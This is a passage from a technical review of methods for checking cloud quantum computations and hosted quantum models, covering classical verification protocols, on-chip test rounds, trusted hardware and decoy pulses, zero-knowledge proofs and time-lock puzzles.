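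Neither experiment came close to running a secure version of the protocol. Carrasco, Elben and colleagues judged in *Theoretical and Experimental Perspectives of Quantum Verification* (2021) that no machine of the time could run it with reasonable security settings, even if the machine made no errors. Zhu and colleagues estimated that their simpler test would need about 1,600 qubits before a classical computer could no longer fake the answers. That is about 15 times as many qubits as Rigetti's 108-qubit machine on Braket has, and Zhu and colleagues expected the number of successive gates to be a bigger obstacle than the number of qubits.

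Checking a whole computation is harder still. The functions have to be secure against a dishonest quantum computer. This rules out one of the two types that Zhu and colleagues tested, because its security depends on large numbers being hard to factor. The server also needs a function for every qubit of the history state. For the circuit with 20 qubits and 100 gates, it would have to evaluate 27 functions and keep the results intact while it waited for the user. These estimates are several years old, but a function with four inputs is still far from one with too many inputs to list.

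*Succinct Classical Verification of Quantum Computation* (2022) presents a protocol, built on Mahadev's measurement protocol, that is designed to keep messages short. *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations in Linear Time* (2022) presents one designed to run in time proportional to the size of the computation. Both still require the server to evaluate cryptographic functions on its qubits.

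### Whether one reply could be enough

Cloud quantum services are designed for users who submit a job and come back later for the results, so a non-interactive protocol would suit these services better than Mahadev's four-message protocol. The user would publish a key once, and the server would send a proof with each answer, without having to store qubits while it waits for the user to reply.

Non-interactive protocols exist in an idealised setting where everyone has access to a perfectly random function. In *Separating Non-Interactive Classical Verification of Quantum Computation from Falsifiable Assumptions*, Barhoush, Morimae and colleagues (2026) study whether such protocols could be proven secure without that function, using only a standard assumption such as learning with errors. Cryptographers usually prove security with a black-box reduction, a procedure that turns any successful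 cheat into a way to break the assumption, without examining how the cheat works. Barhoush and colleagues show that no such reduction exists for protocols that cover QMA, a class of problems in which a quantum state serves as evidence for the answer. Their result depends on an unproven conjecture that some of these problems remain hard even with help from a machine that can find any classical evidence.

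The February 2026 result doesn't cover problems that a quantum computer can solve efficiently by itself, which are the ones a cloud customer would normally submit. Barhoush and colleagues expect a more limited version to hold for those problems, but haven't proved it. The result also doesn't rule out security proofs that examine how the cheat works.

### Verifying samples

Some learning models return samples instead of yes-or-no answers. For instance, a generative model trained on molecules outputs a new molecule each time its circuit runs. The user needs to know that these molecules come from the trained model's distribution, because a dishonest server could return only molecules from a narrow range.

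The user can take a majority vote on yes-or-no answers but not on samples from a generative model, because ten samples may be ten different molecules. Testing a sample's history state with Mahadev's method doesn't help either, because the measurements destroy the state before the user can get a sample from it.

Chung, Lee, Lin and Wu found a partial solution in 2022. The server commits to many history states, and the user tests all but one and takes the sample from the remaining state. If the server spoils one of N states, the chance that the user samples from that state is 1/N, so reducing the chance to one in a million takes a million states.

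*The Entire Quantum Computer on a Classical Leash* (Kalai, Khurana and Raizes, October 2026) claims to remove this limit. In its protocol, the user can test a history state and then take the sample from the same state. The test reveals only whether the measurement results would pass. An honest server's state would pass almost every time, so the test hardly disturbs it. Further cryptography hides the user's decoding key during the test, so the server can't use the key to swap the state afterwards.

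The server then measures the clock. If the clock shows the last step, the other qubits hold the circuit's output, and the server measures them to produce the sample. If it shows an earlier step, the server undoes the steps so far, and the protocol starts again. A circuit with 100 steps would need about 100 attempts on average.

Kalai and colleagues prove that the protocol adds only a negligible soundness error, meaning one that falls faster than any fixed power of the security parameter. The proof again assumes that learning with errors is hard. A dishonest server can still force the protocol to stop. The work is theoretical, and the server would need far more computing resources than Mahadev's protocol requires. The paper is too new for other researchers to have checked it thoroughly. Kalai and colleagues thank ChatGPT 6 for finding an attack on a simpler form of one component and suggesting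 the repair.

Kalai and colleagues use the same tools for remote state preparation, in which a user with only an ordinary computer has the server create a quantum state without letting the server learn how to make it. The technique could replace the photon link in blind quantum computing. Earlier protocols worked only for certain kinds of states, and their error shrank only in inverse proportion to the protocol's length. Kalai and colleagues report that their method works for any state that an efficient circuit of real-valued gates can prepare.

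### Checking what a server has learned

Someone who uses a quantum computer to learn a rule from data may not need to check how the computer found it. If they have data of their own, they can test the rule directly. *Classical Verification of Quantum Learning* (Caro, Hinsche and colleagues, 2023) requires that such a check leave the user only a small chance of accepting a rule much worse than the best one available, whatever the server does.

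Their work assumed a quantum server without noise. *Classical Verification of Quantum Learning Advantages with Noises* (Ma, Su and Deng, 2024) extended it to noisy servers. The server looks for the parity rule that best predicts a label, and a user with an ordinary computer and random labelled examples checks the result. A parity rule selects some of the input bits and predicts 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Even the best rule may be wrong for some inputs.

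Finding the rule from random examples is probably very hard for a classical computer. The problem is closely related to learning with errors, but with arithmetic modulo 2. The quantum server can find the rule because, instead of random examples, it gets quantum states that each combine all possible inputs with their labels. The server applies a Hadamard gate to every qubit of such a state and measures. Half of the runs return a candidate rule, and rules that predict better come up more often.

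More precisely, each rule has a coefficient between −1 and +1, and the rule is right for a fraction (1 + coefficient)/2 of the inputs. The server returns a rule with a probability equal to its coefficient squared, so the squares of all the coefficients add up to 1. The user relies on this total to detect missing rules, in three steps:

1. The user builds a list of candidate rules from the server's samples.
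2. The user estimates each candidate's coefficient from their own labelled examples, squares the estimates and adds them up. If the total is too far below 1, an important rule may be missing, and the user rejects the list.
3. Otherwise the user chooses the rule with the largest coefficient.

Suppose a label follows one parity rule, except that it flips when three other input bits are all 1. The rule is right for seven-eighths of the inputs, so its coefficient is 0.75. Seven other rules have coefficients of +0.25 or −0.25. The squares of all eight coefficients add up to 0.5625 + 7 × 0.0625 = 1. If the server omits the best rule from its list, the total falls to about 0.44. This is below the protocol's threshold of about 0.97 for this case, so the user rejects the list.

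Testing a rule on held-out data would show only how often it is right, while the total also shows whether the server could have left out a better rule. The check works against a server with unlimited computing power, and the server doesn't have to prove that it ran a particular circuit or even used a quantum computer. A parity rule runs on a laptop, so the user doesn't need the server after training. A trained variational circuit still has to run on a quantum computer, and the user would have to trust or verify every later prediction.

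For this check, the user must know the smallest non-zero coefficient, τ, in advance and estimate every listed coefficient to within τ³/8. In the example, τ is 0.25, so the estimates must be accurate to about 0.002. Under the bound that Ma, Su and Deng use, this requires roughly five million labelled examples at 99% confidence. The number of examples doesn't grow with the number of input bits, but it rises steeply as τ gets smaller.

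The server can be slightly noisy. To correct for noise, the user builds up the candidate rules one bit at a time, matches each noisy sample to the closest candidate and keeps the candidates with the most matches. The proof holds for readout errors of up to τ²/10 per qubit, or about 0.6% in the example. More noise may make the user reject an honest server's list, but it doesn't make the user more likely to accept a bad rule.

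The method covers parity rules and inputs that are all equally likely. It also requires that no coefficients lie between zero and τ, which nobody could guarantee for data like the circuit-board pictures. Another difficulty is obtaining the server's quantum data. A program that calculates the label for any input could be used to prepare them, but a user who could run that program on inputs of their choice wouldn't need the quantum server, because classical algorithms could then find the best rule efficiently.

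Ma, Su and Deng's work is theoretical, though they argue that current trapped-ion, superconducting and neutral-atom machines could run an experiment. *Interactive proofs for verifying (quantum) learning and testing* (2024) covers a related case in which the user has a quantum device with limited memory.

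## Trusting the control electronics instead of the whole provider

Mahadev's protocol needs far larger machines than today's, and the Oxford method needs a photon link that IBM and Braket customers don't have. Both are meant for users who trust nothing the provider owns. Users who trust one part of the provider's equipment can use methods with much lower hardware requirements. The trusted part is usually the control electronics, the computers and signal generators that turn a circuit into pulses.

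### Test rounds on a commercial machine

Gustiani, Leichtle and colleagues (2024), in *On-Chip Verified Quantum Computation with an Ion-Trap Quantum Processing Unit*, tried this approach on H1-1, a 20-qubit trapped-ion machine made by Quantinuum, which employs one of the six researchers. They mixed test rounds with computation rounds, as in the Oxford experiment, but the client had no quantum device, so H1-1 itself prepared the qubits at random angles and checked the test results.

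Every shot needs new random angles, but cloud software normally repeats one fixed circuit for all the shots. The team therefore made the circuit produce its own random bits by putting qubits into an equal combination of 0 and 1 and measuring them. The controller keeps eight bits for each qubit in the measurement pattern. Three pick one of the eight angles, and others record whether the qubit is a trap or a dummy and whether to flip its result. The controller reads these bits and chooses the gates while the computation runs. A sample of 20,000 random bits passed four standard statistical tests, which can find obvious patterns but can't prove that the bits are unpredictable.

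H1-1 can also measure a qubit, reset it and reuse it in the same run, so the measurement pattern can have more points, or vertices, than the machine has qubits. A pattern with eight vertices needed only three qubits, and the largest pattern had 52.

The client accepts the majority answer if few enough tests fail. Gustiani and colleagues give the limit as

(1/k) × (1 − 2p)/(2 − 2p),

where k is the number of colours in the pattern and p is the probability that a perfect machine gives the wrong answer. With two colours and p = 0, the limit is 25%. If a perfect machine were wrong 10% of the time, it would be about 22%.

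The first experiment searched a list of four items for a marked one, with 1,000 shots for each possible position. The machine found the right item every time, with a failure rate well below 25%. The second experiment used grids of CNOT gates, whose correct output is easy to calculate. On H1-1, the average failure rate stayed below 25% for every grid, including the one with 52 vertices. The team also ran larger grids on an emulator, a classical program that imitates the machine's noise. The failure rate reached about 25% for the largest patterns, although about 80% of the outputs were correct. The real machine would probably do slightly worse on these grids, because it did worse than the emulator in most of the search experiments.

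Tests fail more often than outputs because a test fails if any of its traps is wrong. About 26 of the 52 vertices are traps. If they fail independently, each must be right about 98.9% of the time to keep the test failure rate below 25%. In Oxford, the first trap was wrong in 20.1% of tests, so H1-1 is a much better machine for this purpose. But roughly half of the 1,000 shots were tests, so the standard error near the 25% limit is about two percentage points. A client would need more shots to rely on a result that close to the limit.

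The limit also applies only to answers decided by majority vote. For an expectation value with an error of at most 0.2, the proof by Yang and colleagues holds only if fewer than 5% of the tests fail.

### What the H1-1 result assumes

The security proof assumes that the provider operates all the classical computing and control honestly, so the quantum processor receives the right instructions. It also assumes that noise in preparing the qubits doesn't depend on the secret settings. If the machine prepared dummies and traps more accurately than the qubits used for computation, the tests would make the computation look better than it was.

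Gustiani and colleagues checked the second assumption with tomography, which reconstructs a quantum state by measuring many copies of it in different directions. They prepared a qubit at each of the eight secret angles and measured it in three directions, with 3,000 shots per direction. The average fidelity was 0.9994. The single noise process that best explained all eight states still left an average difference of 0.011 per preparation, on a scale where 2 means perfectly distinguishable states.

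Some of this difference may be sampling error, since 3,000 shots determine an expectation value only to within about 0.018. But the proof has to allow for it, so the soundness error (the largest probability of accepting a wrong result) may grow by up to 0.011 for every qubit prepared. The increase could reach 0.57 for one round with 52 vertices and exceed 1 for two rounds, in which case the bound guarantees nothing. Gustiani and colleagues think the bound may be much looser than necessary and leave a tighter one for later work. The tomography makes the assumption plausible but doesn't yet provide a usable numerical guarantee for the 52-vertex run.

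The method detects faults in an honestly run machine but not cheating by a malicious provider, because the provider's controller holds all the secrets. A dishonest operator could read the bit that marks a test round, run that round properly and falsify the results of the others. For the same reason, the method gives no blindness, so the provider can copy the circuit and the data.

It is still useful to someone who trusts the operator but not the machine's condition. The client needs no special equipment, and the failure rate also indicates how well the machine would run other circuits with the same pattern.

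### How a remote user can check which code is running

A provider's promise to run its control software honestly would be more convincing if the user could check which software was running. In classical computing, remote attestation allows this kind of check. It relies on a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer meant to keep the machine's owner from reading or changing what runs inside it. *QEnclave* (Ma, Kashefi and colleagues, 2021) gives bank smartcards and Intel's SGX processors as examples.

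In outline, attestation works like this:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds a private signing key into the chip and publishes the matching public key.
2. The user sends the chip a new random number, so that the provider can't answer with an old report.
3. The chip measures the program in its isolated area by computing a hash, a short string of bits that changes completely if anyone alters the program.
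4. The chip signs a report containing the hash and the random number.
5. The user checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with that of the program they expected.
6. If both match, the user sets up an encrypted connection to the program and sends it the data.

Suppose a provider changed one line of its control program to make it skip every tenth gate. The hash would no longer match, and the user would stop before sending anything. But the hash would still match if the published program already contained the fault, so the user, or somebody the user trusts, has to inspect the program first. The user also has to trust the manufacturer, the isolation and the secrecy of the signing key.

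Attestation could support the assumption of honest control on a machine like H1-1. An isolated controller could also keep the random settings secret from the operator, but it would still have to send them to the quantum processor as analogue laser or microwave pulses, which anyone with access to the equipment could measure. Ordinary encryption can't protect these pulses because the qubits respond to them directly and can't decrypt anything.

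### Hiding real pulses among decoys

In *Hardware Architecture for a Quantum Computer Trusted Execution Environment* (2023), Trochatos, Lu and colleagues at Yale proposed a design for superconducting machines. The user adds decoy pulses to the circuit, and small switches inside the refrigerator that cools the processor remove them just before they reach the qubits. The group trusts the inside of the refrigerator and assumes that the provider can watch everything outside it.

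The user transpiles the circuit locally and divides it into periods of 35.5 nanoseconds, the length of a single-qubit gate on the IBM machines of the time. They fill empty periods with decoy gates and write a list, called a bitmap, with one bit for each control line in each period. A 1 means the switch should block the pulse. The user encrypts the bitmap with a key that only the hardware in the refrigerator can use, and sends it with the circuit. The provider generates all the pulses without knowing which are real.

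The user can hide the results in a similar way. Each qubit's last gate swaps 0 and 1, and the hardware blocks a random selection of these gates in each shot. It sends the user an encrypted record of the flips that were applied. The provider sees only scrambled results, which the user can unscramble with the record.

Trochatos and colleagues couldn't install switches in IBM's refrigerators, so they emulated them on a seven-qubit IBM machine by replacing the decoys with delays. The circuits became 8 to 12 times as deep on average, which gave the qubits more time to lose their states. With perfect switches, the output distributions differed from those of the unmodified circuits by 0.16 to 0.25, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

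The most frequent answer usually stays the same after a change of this size, but a difference of 0.16 could turn an expectation value of +0.80 into +0.48. In *Trusted execution environments for quantum computers*, the 2025 follow-up by Trochatos, Xu and colleagues, a version with shorter delays gave the right dominant answer in all 22 benchmark circuits. With the longest delays, the share fell to nearly 90%. These results are encouraging for a search algorithm, but they don't show that a variational circuit would train properly.

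The added hardware would use about 180 milliwatts of the roughly one watt of cooling power available at the stage where the group wants to mount it. The group found no earlier work on cryptographic hardware running at such low temperatures, so this part of the design also needs testing.

### How much the decoys hide

The group estimated the protection by counting the circuits consistent with the visible pulses. For the same six-qubit benchmark at the highest setting, the 2023 paper gives about 2³⁸ possibilities and the 2025 paper about 2¹²²⁶⁴. Most of the increase comes from a new formula, which treats the choices in different time slots as independent. An attacker who knows the algorithm has fewer possibilities to consider. For this case, the 2025 paper quotes an upper estimate of about 2³³³⁰, but its lower estimate works out at about 2¹⁷⁵, which is still too many to try one by one.

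But an attacker may not need to try them one by one. Training sends almost the same circuit thousands of times, so if the user draws new decoys for every job, a pulse that appears in the same place each time is probably real. Using the same decoys throughout training would avoid this.

A more serious weakness for machine learning is that the published method lets the provider read the rotation angles. On the IBM machine in the experiment, a rotation by a chosen angle consists of fixed pulses and phase changes called RZ gates. The control software makes the phase changes by adjusting later pulses, so there are no separate RZ pulses for a switch to block. The method hides the fixed pulses among decoys but leaves the user's RZ gates in the circuit, which the provider receives in plain text. In a variational circuit, those gates contain the input features and the trained angles, so the provider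 could read these numbers even if it didn't know how they all relate. The 2025 version allows other kinds of decoy gate, so users might be able to add false angles.

Trochatos and colleagues also describe a second design, CASQUE, that moves pulses between control lines instead of adding many decoys. The user shuffles the pulses and encrypts the instructions for putting them back. A network of switches inside the refrigerator sends each pulse to its proper qubit. Three identical pulses can be arranged across six qubits in 20 ways in each period. Every qubit responds to its own frequency, so the design also moves the mixers, which set the pulses' frequencies, into the refrigerator.

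The basic version doesn't hide CNOT gates, because their pulses differ too much from one pair of qubits to another. An extended version adds dummy qubits and dummy gates to make the real ones harder to identify. The group built the digital control circuit and tested it with real switches, using signals from a generator in place of a quantum computer's pulses.

The provider would also have to change its software, and the 2025 paper includes designs for system software and operating-system support. The scheduler has to deliver the encrypted instructions with the right job, start the switches at the same moment as the pulses, and return the record of flipped results. It must also stop the provider's compiler from optimising the circuit. A compiler normally deletes two X gates in a row because they cancel out, and the bitmap would then no longer match the pulses.

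All these designs assume an honest-but-curious provider, so they keep it from reading parts of the circuit but don't stop it from changing a pulse before it enters the refrigerator. The user also has to trust the manufacturer. The Yale group treats the manufacturer and the cloud provider as separate even when they are divisions of the same company, as at IBM, but this may not reassure a customer who distrusts IBM as a cloud provider.

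### A trusted module that only rotates qubits

The QEnclave design puts less inside the trusted hardware and protects against a malicious provider. It replaces the photon link in blind quantum computing with a small module attached to the provider's machine. The provider supplies a qubit, and the module rotates it by one of the eight secret angles, returns it, and sends the angle to the client over an encrypted connection. The client and provider then follow the blind protocol used in Oxford.

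The module doesn't have to create or measure qubits, and the provider may control where they come from. Ma and colleagues prove that this doesn't weaken the blindness. A qubit's state can be written as a two-by-two table whose diagonal entries give the probabilities of reading 0 and 1. The rotation doesn't change those entries, but it multiplies the other two by e^(−iθ) and e^(iθ), where θ is the secret angle.

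If the angle is 180° larger, both of those entries change sign, so the average of the two cases contains only the probabilities, which are the same for every θ. As in the Oxford experiment, the provider can't tell which of the two angles is the real one, so it learns nothing from the qubit, even if it supplied that qubit and kept another one entangled with it.

QEnclave hides the computation but doesn't verify the answer. The Oxford tests use dummy qubits set to 0 or 1, and the module's rotations can't produce either from the usual starting state. Ma and colleagues leave open whether a module this simple could support verification.

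Ma and colleagues propose building the module from an ordinary trusted execution environment and a protected connection to the device that rotates the qubits. The connection is the difficult part. In a superconducting machine, for example, a provider that could measure the rotation pulse would learn the secret angle. They compare the protection needed to that of commercial security modules, which are certified for tamper resistance. Their paper gives a design and a proof but doesn't report a working module.

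### Checking the instructions inside the controller

A user may care more about whether the provider ran the right circuit than about who could read it. In *CHEQ*, Hrdá, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) propose adding hash engines to the controller to help verify this. They designed the engines for QICK, an open-source controller based on a programmable chip.

The engines can hash the whole circuit as it arrives, the settings for each pulse, or the final instructions to the converters that produce the analogue signal. The settings include the pulse's frequency, phase, length, strength, starting time and output line. If someone in the data centre changes a rotation from 90° to 80° before it reaches an engine, the hash will differ from the one the user expected.

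More detailed checks make it easier to locate a change but produce more data. For a circuit with 100 gates, a single 256-bit hash shows only that something has changed. Hashing every instruction separately at six points in the controller can show where the change happened, but produces 153,600 bits, or about 19 kilobytes. Hrdá and colleagues estimate that the simplest version of their design would take 400 nanoseconds and add 5% to the controller's programmable logic, while the most detailed would take 7.5 microseconds and add 20%. They don't report testing the design with a quantum processor.

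The user also needs to know what the hash should be. This is simple for the whole circuit if the user transpiles it and the provider leaves it unchanged. For individual pulses, the user needs the exact settings from the provider's latest calibration.

CHEQ has a larger gap if the provider itself is dishonest. The provider has the circuit, so it can calculate the correct hash without running anything. To be convincing, the hash would need to be signed, together with a new random number for each job, using a key that the provider can't use. Hrdá and colleagues assume that the controller is trustworthy and suggest attestation as future work.

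| Proposal | What it protects | From whom | Trusted part | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip test rounds | Correctness of a majority answer | Nobody malicious; it detects faults | All classical control | Run on H1-1 |
| Decoy pulses | Parts of the circuit, and results if the user chooses | A provider that only watches | Switches and keys in the refrigerator | Designed; effects emulated on IBM machines |
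| CASQUE | Which qubits the pulses act on, and results | A provider that only watches | Switching network, mixers and keys in the refrigerator | Designed; control circuit and switches tested on a bench |
| QEnclave | The computation and its data | A malicious provider | Rotation module and its connections | Designed, with a proof of blindness |
| CHEQ | Instructions sent to the converters | Someone who alters them before the hash | Controller | Designed, with size and timing estimates |

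### What a signed report can't measure

Even a signed hash from an honest controller would cover only the digital instructions. After the converters, the pulses travel through cables and other components to the processor. Suppose someone inserts a part that weakens every pulse by 10%. The rotation angle is proportional to the pulse strength, so a 90° rotation becomes 81°. A qubit that starts at 0 should have an expectation value of 0 after the 90° rotation, but after 81° the value is cos 81°, or about +0.16. The hash is still correct because the instructions haven't changed.

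The same problem would arise if the provider connected the controller to a cheaper processor, or if the right processor drifted after calibration. Results return as analogue signals that the electronics must convert into 0s and 1s. CHEQ doesn't cover this step, so a provider could also change the counts after a correct run.

Test rounds could help with some of these problems because they measure how the processor behaves. An attested controller could choose the random settings, run the tests and sign the failure rate. Weak pulses or a bad processor would make more tests fail. But H1-1 gets its random bits from its own qubits, so a provider that tampered with the processor might be able to predict them. The controller would need a separate source of randomness. It would also have to hide its pulses, or the provider could recognise a test round from the analogue signals and interfere only with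 the other rounds. None of the five proposals combines all these parts.

### Attacks by someone with access to the hardware

Attestation also depends on the signing key staying secret. In 2025, several research groups showed that an attacker with physical access to a server could defeat widely used trusted execution environments. They placed a small circuit board between the processor and its memory to observe or redirect the encrypted data. The encryption always turned the same data at the same address into the same encrypted text, which revealed information. Some groups recovered signing keys, which an attacker can use to sign a report for a program that isn't running in a protected environment.

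Chip makers generally say that their products aren't designed to withstand this kind of physical attack. Researchers have proposed memory encryption whose output never repeats and which detects old or altered data, but it slows the computer down and needs new hardware. Another proposal is to accept reports only from machines in guarded buildings. This helps against outsiders and other customers, but not against a quantum cloud provider, which owns the building and employs the technicians.

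The refrigerator that holds the qubits is harder to open unnoticed than a server, because opening it changes the temperature and pressure and destroys the qubits' state. The 2023 Yale design includes a battery-powered detector that erases the stored secrets when someone opens the refrigerator. But operators also have to open it for repairs, and afterwards the user has to trust whoever confirms that the switches are still in place and that the hardware holding the keys is genuine.

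A provider may be able to recover the real circuit without opening the refrigerator. Trochatos and colleagues acknowledge that this may be possible if the switches use different amounts of power when they block a pulse and when they let it through, and the provider can measure the difference. They leave such attacks outside their threat model.

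## Proving that a hosted model produced an answer

Blind computing, Mahadev's protocol and attested controllers all start from a quantum circuit that the user knows, but the customer of a finished model doesn't know its circuit. A factory might send a picture of a circuit board to a hosted quantum classifier and get back "short circuit" without seeing the model's gates or trained angles. The model's owner usually prefers to keep these secret, because anyone who had the angles could copy the model.

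This customer needs three kinds of evidence. The owner has to commit to one model in advance, because otherwise the owner could switch to a cheaper one at any time. Each answer has to come with proof that the committed model produced it. The customer also needs a reason to think the model is good, because an owner can commit to a bad model and run it faithfully.

### Fixing the model in advance

A cryptographic commitment lets the owner fix a model in advance without revealing it. The owner publishes a hash of the circuit, its angles and a long random number. Any later change to the model would change the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second model with the same hash. The random number keeps the model secret by preventing a competitor from guessing the angles and checking the guess against the published hash.

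An auditor who receives the angles and the random number can check them against the committed hash. Customers can't do this without seeing the model, so they need a proof that refers to the commitment without opening it. If auditors and customers use the same commitment, the owner can't show auditors one circuit and serve customers another.

### Checking an answer without seeing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A customer can check an answer against a commitment, as in this example of a very small model with two secret weights, 7 and 4. The model multiplies each weight by an input and adds the results, using arithmetic that wraps around at 11. For the inputs 3 and 2, the sum is 3 × 7 + 2 × 4 = 29, which wraps around to give the answer 7.

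The owner commits to the weights by publishing 2⁷ and 2⁴, wrapped around at 23, which gives 13 and 16. (Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps when they wrap around at 23, which is why the model's own arithmetic uses 11.) The customer raises each published number to the power of the matching input and multiplies:

13³ × 16² → 12 × 3 = 36 → 13.

The customer then raises 2 to the claimed answer, 7. The result is 128, which also wraps around to 13, so the answer is right. A false answer of 8 would give 2⁸ = 256, which wraps around to 3. The check works because multiplying powers of 2 adds their exponents, so the customer can do the model's sum without knowing the weights.

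With such small numbers, the customer could find the weights by trying all eleven possibilities for each. Real systems use numbers with dozens or hundreds of digits, and nobody knows a fast way to find the weights on an ordinary computer when the numbers are that large.

Real models also multiply secret numbers together and apply more complicated functions, so they need a more general proof. The owner's software lists every addition and multiplication in a table, with all the intermediate values, and encodes the table as polynomials. If every row is correct, the polynomials satisfy a certain equation at every point. One wrong row breaks the equation at almost every point, so the customer only has to check a random one. If the polynomials have degree one million, a false table can pass at no more than about a million points out of roughly 10⁷⁶. Random values mixed into the table hide the secrets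 at the points the customer checks. To avoid an exchange of messages, the software chooses the random point by hashing its own commitments.

Researchers already use such proofs for conventional neural networks. Qu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *VerfCNN, Optimal Complexity zkSNARK for Convolutional Neural Networks*, apply them to image-recognition networks whose providers might not run the model they promised. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, presents a version that doesn't need a trusted party to set it up.

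### Turning a quantum network into arithmetic

*zkQML* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to quantum machine learning. This short student abstract from the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence describes a prototype for a four-qubit variational circuit.

A four-qubit state has 16 amplitudes, each with a real and an imaginary part, so the software must track 32 real numbers. Proof systems work with whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, so zkQML multiplies each number by a fixed scale and rounds the result. At a scale of 10,000, for example, 0.7071 becomes 7,071, and −0.7071 becomes the prime minus 7,071.

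A gate then becomes a set of multiplications and additions. A rotation by 1 radian, for instance, multiplies amplitudes by the cosine and sine of 0.5. The proof system can't calculate a cosine directly, so zkQML replaces it with a short polynomial. One such polynomial is

cos t ≈ 1 − t²/2 + t⁴/24,

which gives 0.87760 for t = 0.5, where the true value is 0.87758. For a gate that acts only when a control qubit is 1, the software uses a mask to leave the other amplitudes unchanged.

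Lee and colleagues compared this arithmetic with a standard quantum simulator for circuits of one to four layers, trained on the handwritten digits in MNIST. The fidelity was at least 0.99965 at every depth. The total variation distance, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are on a scale from 0 to 1, was between 0.006 and 0.009. A distance of 0.009 can move an expectation value by at most 0.018, which is less than the random error of up to 0.03 from 1,000 shots. A shift this small could change a prediction only when the model's two highest outputs were almost equal. The error didn't grow steadily with depth, but four layers are too few to show how it behaves in deep circuits.

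Lee and colleagues built the proofs on a desktop processor with Halo2, an existing tool. They don't report proof times, proof sizes or how many digits the model classified correctly, so only the accuracy of the arithmetic supports their claim that the method is practical. They also don't describe a public commitment to the model. Without one, a proof shows only that some set of angles produced the answer, and the owner could use a different set for the next customer.

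Halo2 is also vulnerable to quantum computers. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) lists security against them as one of five properties that matter when people use these proofs to check machine learning. Halo2's security depends on the same kind of problem as the example with the weights 7 and 4, and a large enough quantum computer could solve that problem and forge proofs. No such machine exists yet, but a quantum cloud provider is more likely than most organisations to own one if it is built.

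### What the zkQML proof covers

The proof covers only the arithmetic, so a provider could produce a valid one on an ordinary server without owning any quantum hardware. If the provider did run the circuit on a real quantum computer, the proof system could accept the measured counts as an input, but it could not verify that they were measured rather than invented. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the proof needs no quantum execution and leave real, noisy machines for later work.

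*Classical Obfuscation of Quantum Circuits via Publicly-Verifiable QFHE* (2025) defines a succinct proof as one about a classical, deterministic computation, which always gives the same output for the same input. This limits what such a proof can show about a hosted quantum model, because measurements of a quantum circuit generally vary between runs on the same input.

The method also works only for circuits that a classical computer can simulate, because it proves the simulation's arithmetic. A single-qubit gate updates every amplitude, and each update takes about eight multiplications, so one gate takes about 128 multiplications for four qubits, 8.4 million for 20 and 8.6 billion for 30. Proving a calculation also takes much more computation than doing it, and Qu and colleagues describe the overhead as significant even for conventional networks. Simulation shortcuts such as matrix product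 states might help, because they also consist of arithmetic that can be proved.

A method like zkQML could still be useful for small models. An owner could run the classical version, commit to it publicly and give customers strong evidence of which model produced an answer. But the customers would then have little reason to pay for quantum hardware.

### Evidence that the model is any good

The simplest way for a customer to check quality is to test the model on their own labelled examples. If the customer mixes these with real queries and withholds the labels, the provider can't easily tell them apart. Detecting a small shortfall in accuracy takes many examples.

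*Efficient and Practical Black-Box Verification of Quantum Metric Learning Algorithms* (Shokry, Sadeghi and Kandemir, 2026) describes a more direct test for a particular kind of model, which turns each input into the state of a qubit. The owner claims that the states for two classes are far apart. The customer sends unlabelled inputs from both classes and receives a qubit for each. For each class, the customer measures a third of the qubits in each of three directions, which is enough to work out the average state. The customer then calculates the angle between the two average states. An angle of 90° means that a measurement can separate the classes perfectly.

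In simulations, the estimated angles were close to the true ones. The customer doesn't need to know the circuit, but has to receive and measure qubits, which requires a quantum link like the one in Oxford. The number of measurement settings also grows exponentially with the number of qubits in the model. A good result shows that the provider can separate the classes for the inputs tested, but it doesn't show how. A provider with a good conventional classifier could also get a good result by labeling each input and sending back a qubit set to 0 or 1.

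### Letting third parties check a result

If a user and a provider have a dispute, an auditor or a court may need to check the answer. Mahadev's protocol doesn't allow this directly, because only someone with the secret trapdoor can check the provider's proof. If the user publishes the trapdoor before receiving the proof, the provider can use it to forge one. The user could publish it afterwards, but would then have to stay available or find a trusted party to hold the trapdoor.

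Mohammed, Abadi and Mahdi (2026), in *Time-Delayed Publicly Verifiable Quantum Computation for Classical Verifiers*, solve this by locking the trapdoor in a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. An older type of puzzle, based on repeated squaring, illustrates the principle. For example, starting from 2 and squaring ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77, gives 16. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so using more computers doesn't speed up the calculation.

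The person who made the puzzle knows that 77 is 7 × 11 and can take a shortcut. Squaring 2 ten times gives 2 to the power 1,024. Because the maker knows the factors, they can replace this exponent with its remainder after dividing by 6 × 10 = 60. The remainder is 4, and 2⁴ is 16. The maker then uses the result to mask the secret. A real puzzle uses a number too large to factor and far more squarings.

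A large quantum computer could factor the number, so this type of puzzle is a poor choice when the suspect owns quantum computers. Mohammed and colleagues use a newer type whose security depends on a variant of learning with errors. Their protocol has four steps:

1. The user publishes the circuit, the locked trapdoor, a commitment to the trapdoor and a deadline. The user can then go offline.
2. The provider runs the circuit, produces a proof and gets a timestamp for it from a public service such as a blockchain.
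3. The provider or anyone else solves the puzzle and publishes the trapdoor.
4. A third party checks that the timestamp is earlier than the deadline, that the trapdoor matches the commitment and that the proof is valid.

The provider can't forge a proof without the trapdoor, and it can't solve the puzzle that reveals the trapdoor until after the deadline. The commitment stops the provider from publishing a false trapdoor that would make a bad proof look valid.

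This depends on the user estimating the provider's speed correctly. Suppose the user sets a deadline of 90 seconds and a puzzle that should take just as long to solve. If the provider's processor is twice as fast as expected, it will find the trapdoor after 45 seconds and have another 45 to forge a proof. The user can make the puzzle much longer than the deadline requires, but then everyone has to wait longer to check the result. The deadline also has to allow for time in the queue, or an honest provider could miss it.

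Neither the user nor the third party needs quantum equipment, but the provider needs a machine that can run a version of Mahadev's protocol, which is far beyond current hardware. Mohammed and colleagues timed Amazon's classical simulator on various circuits and measured how long their puzzles took to make and solve, but they didn't test the protocol. Random circuits with up to 15 qubits ran in 2 to 229 milliseconds, and the matching puzzles took 14 to 463 milliseconds to solve. Each puzzle took less than 0.1 milliseconds to make, after a setup that took between 1.4 seconds and two minutes and served 20 puzzles.

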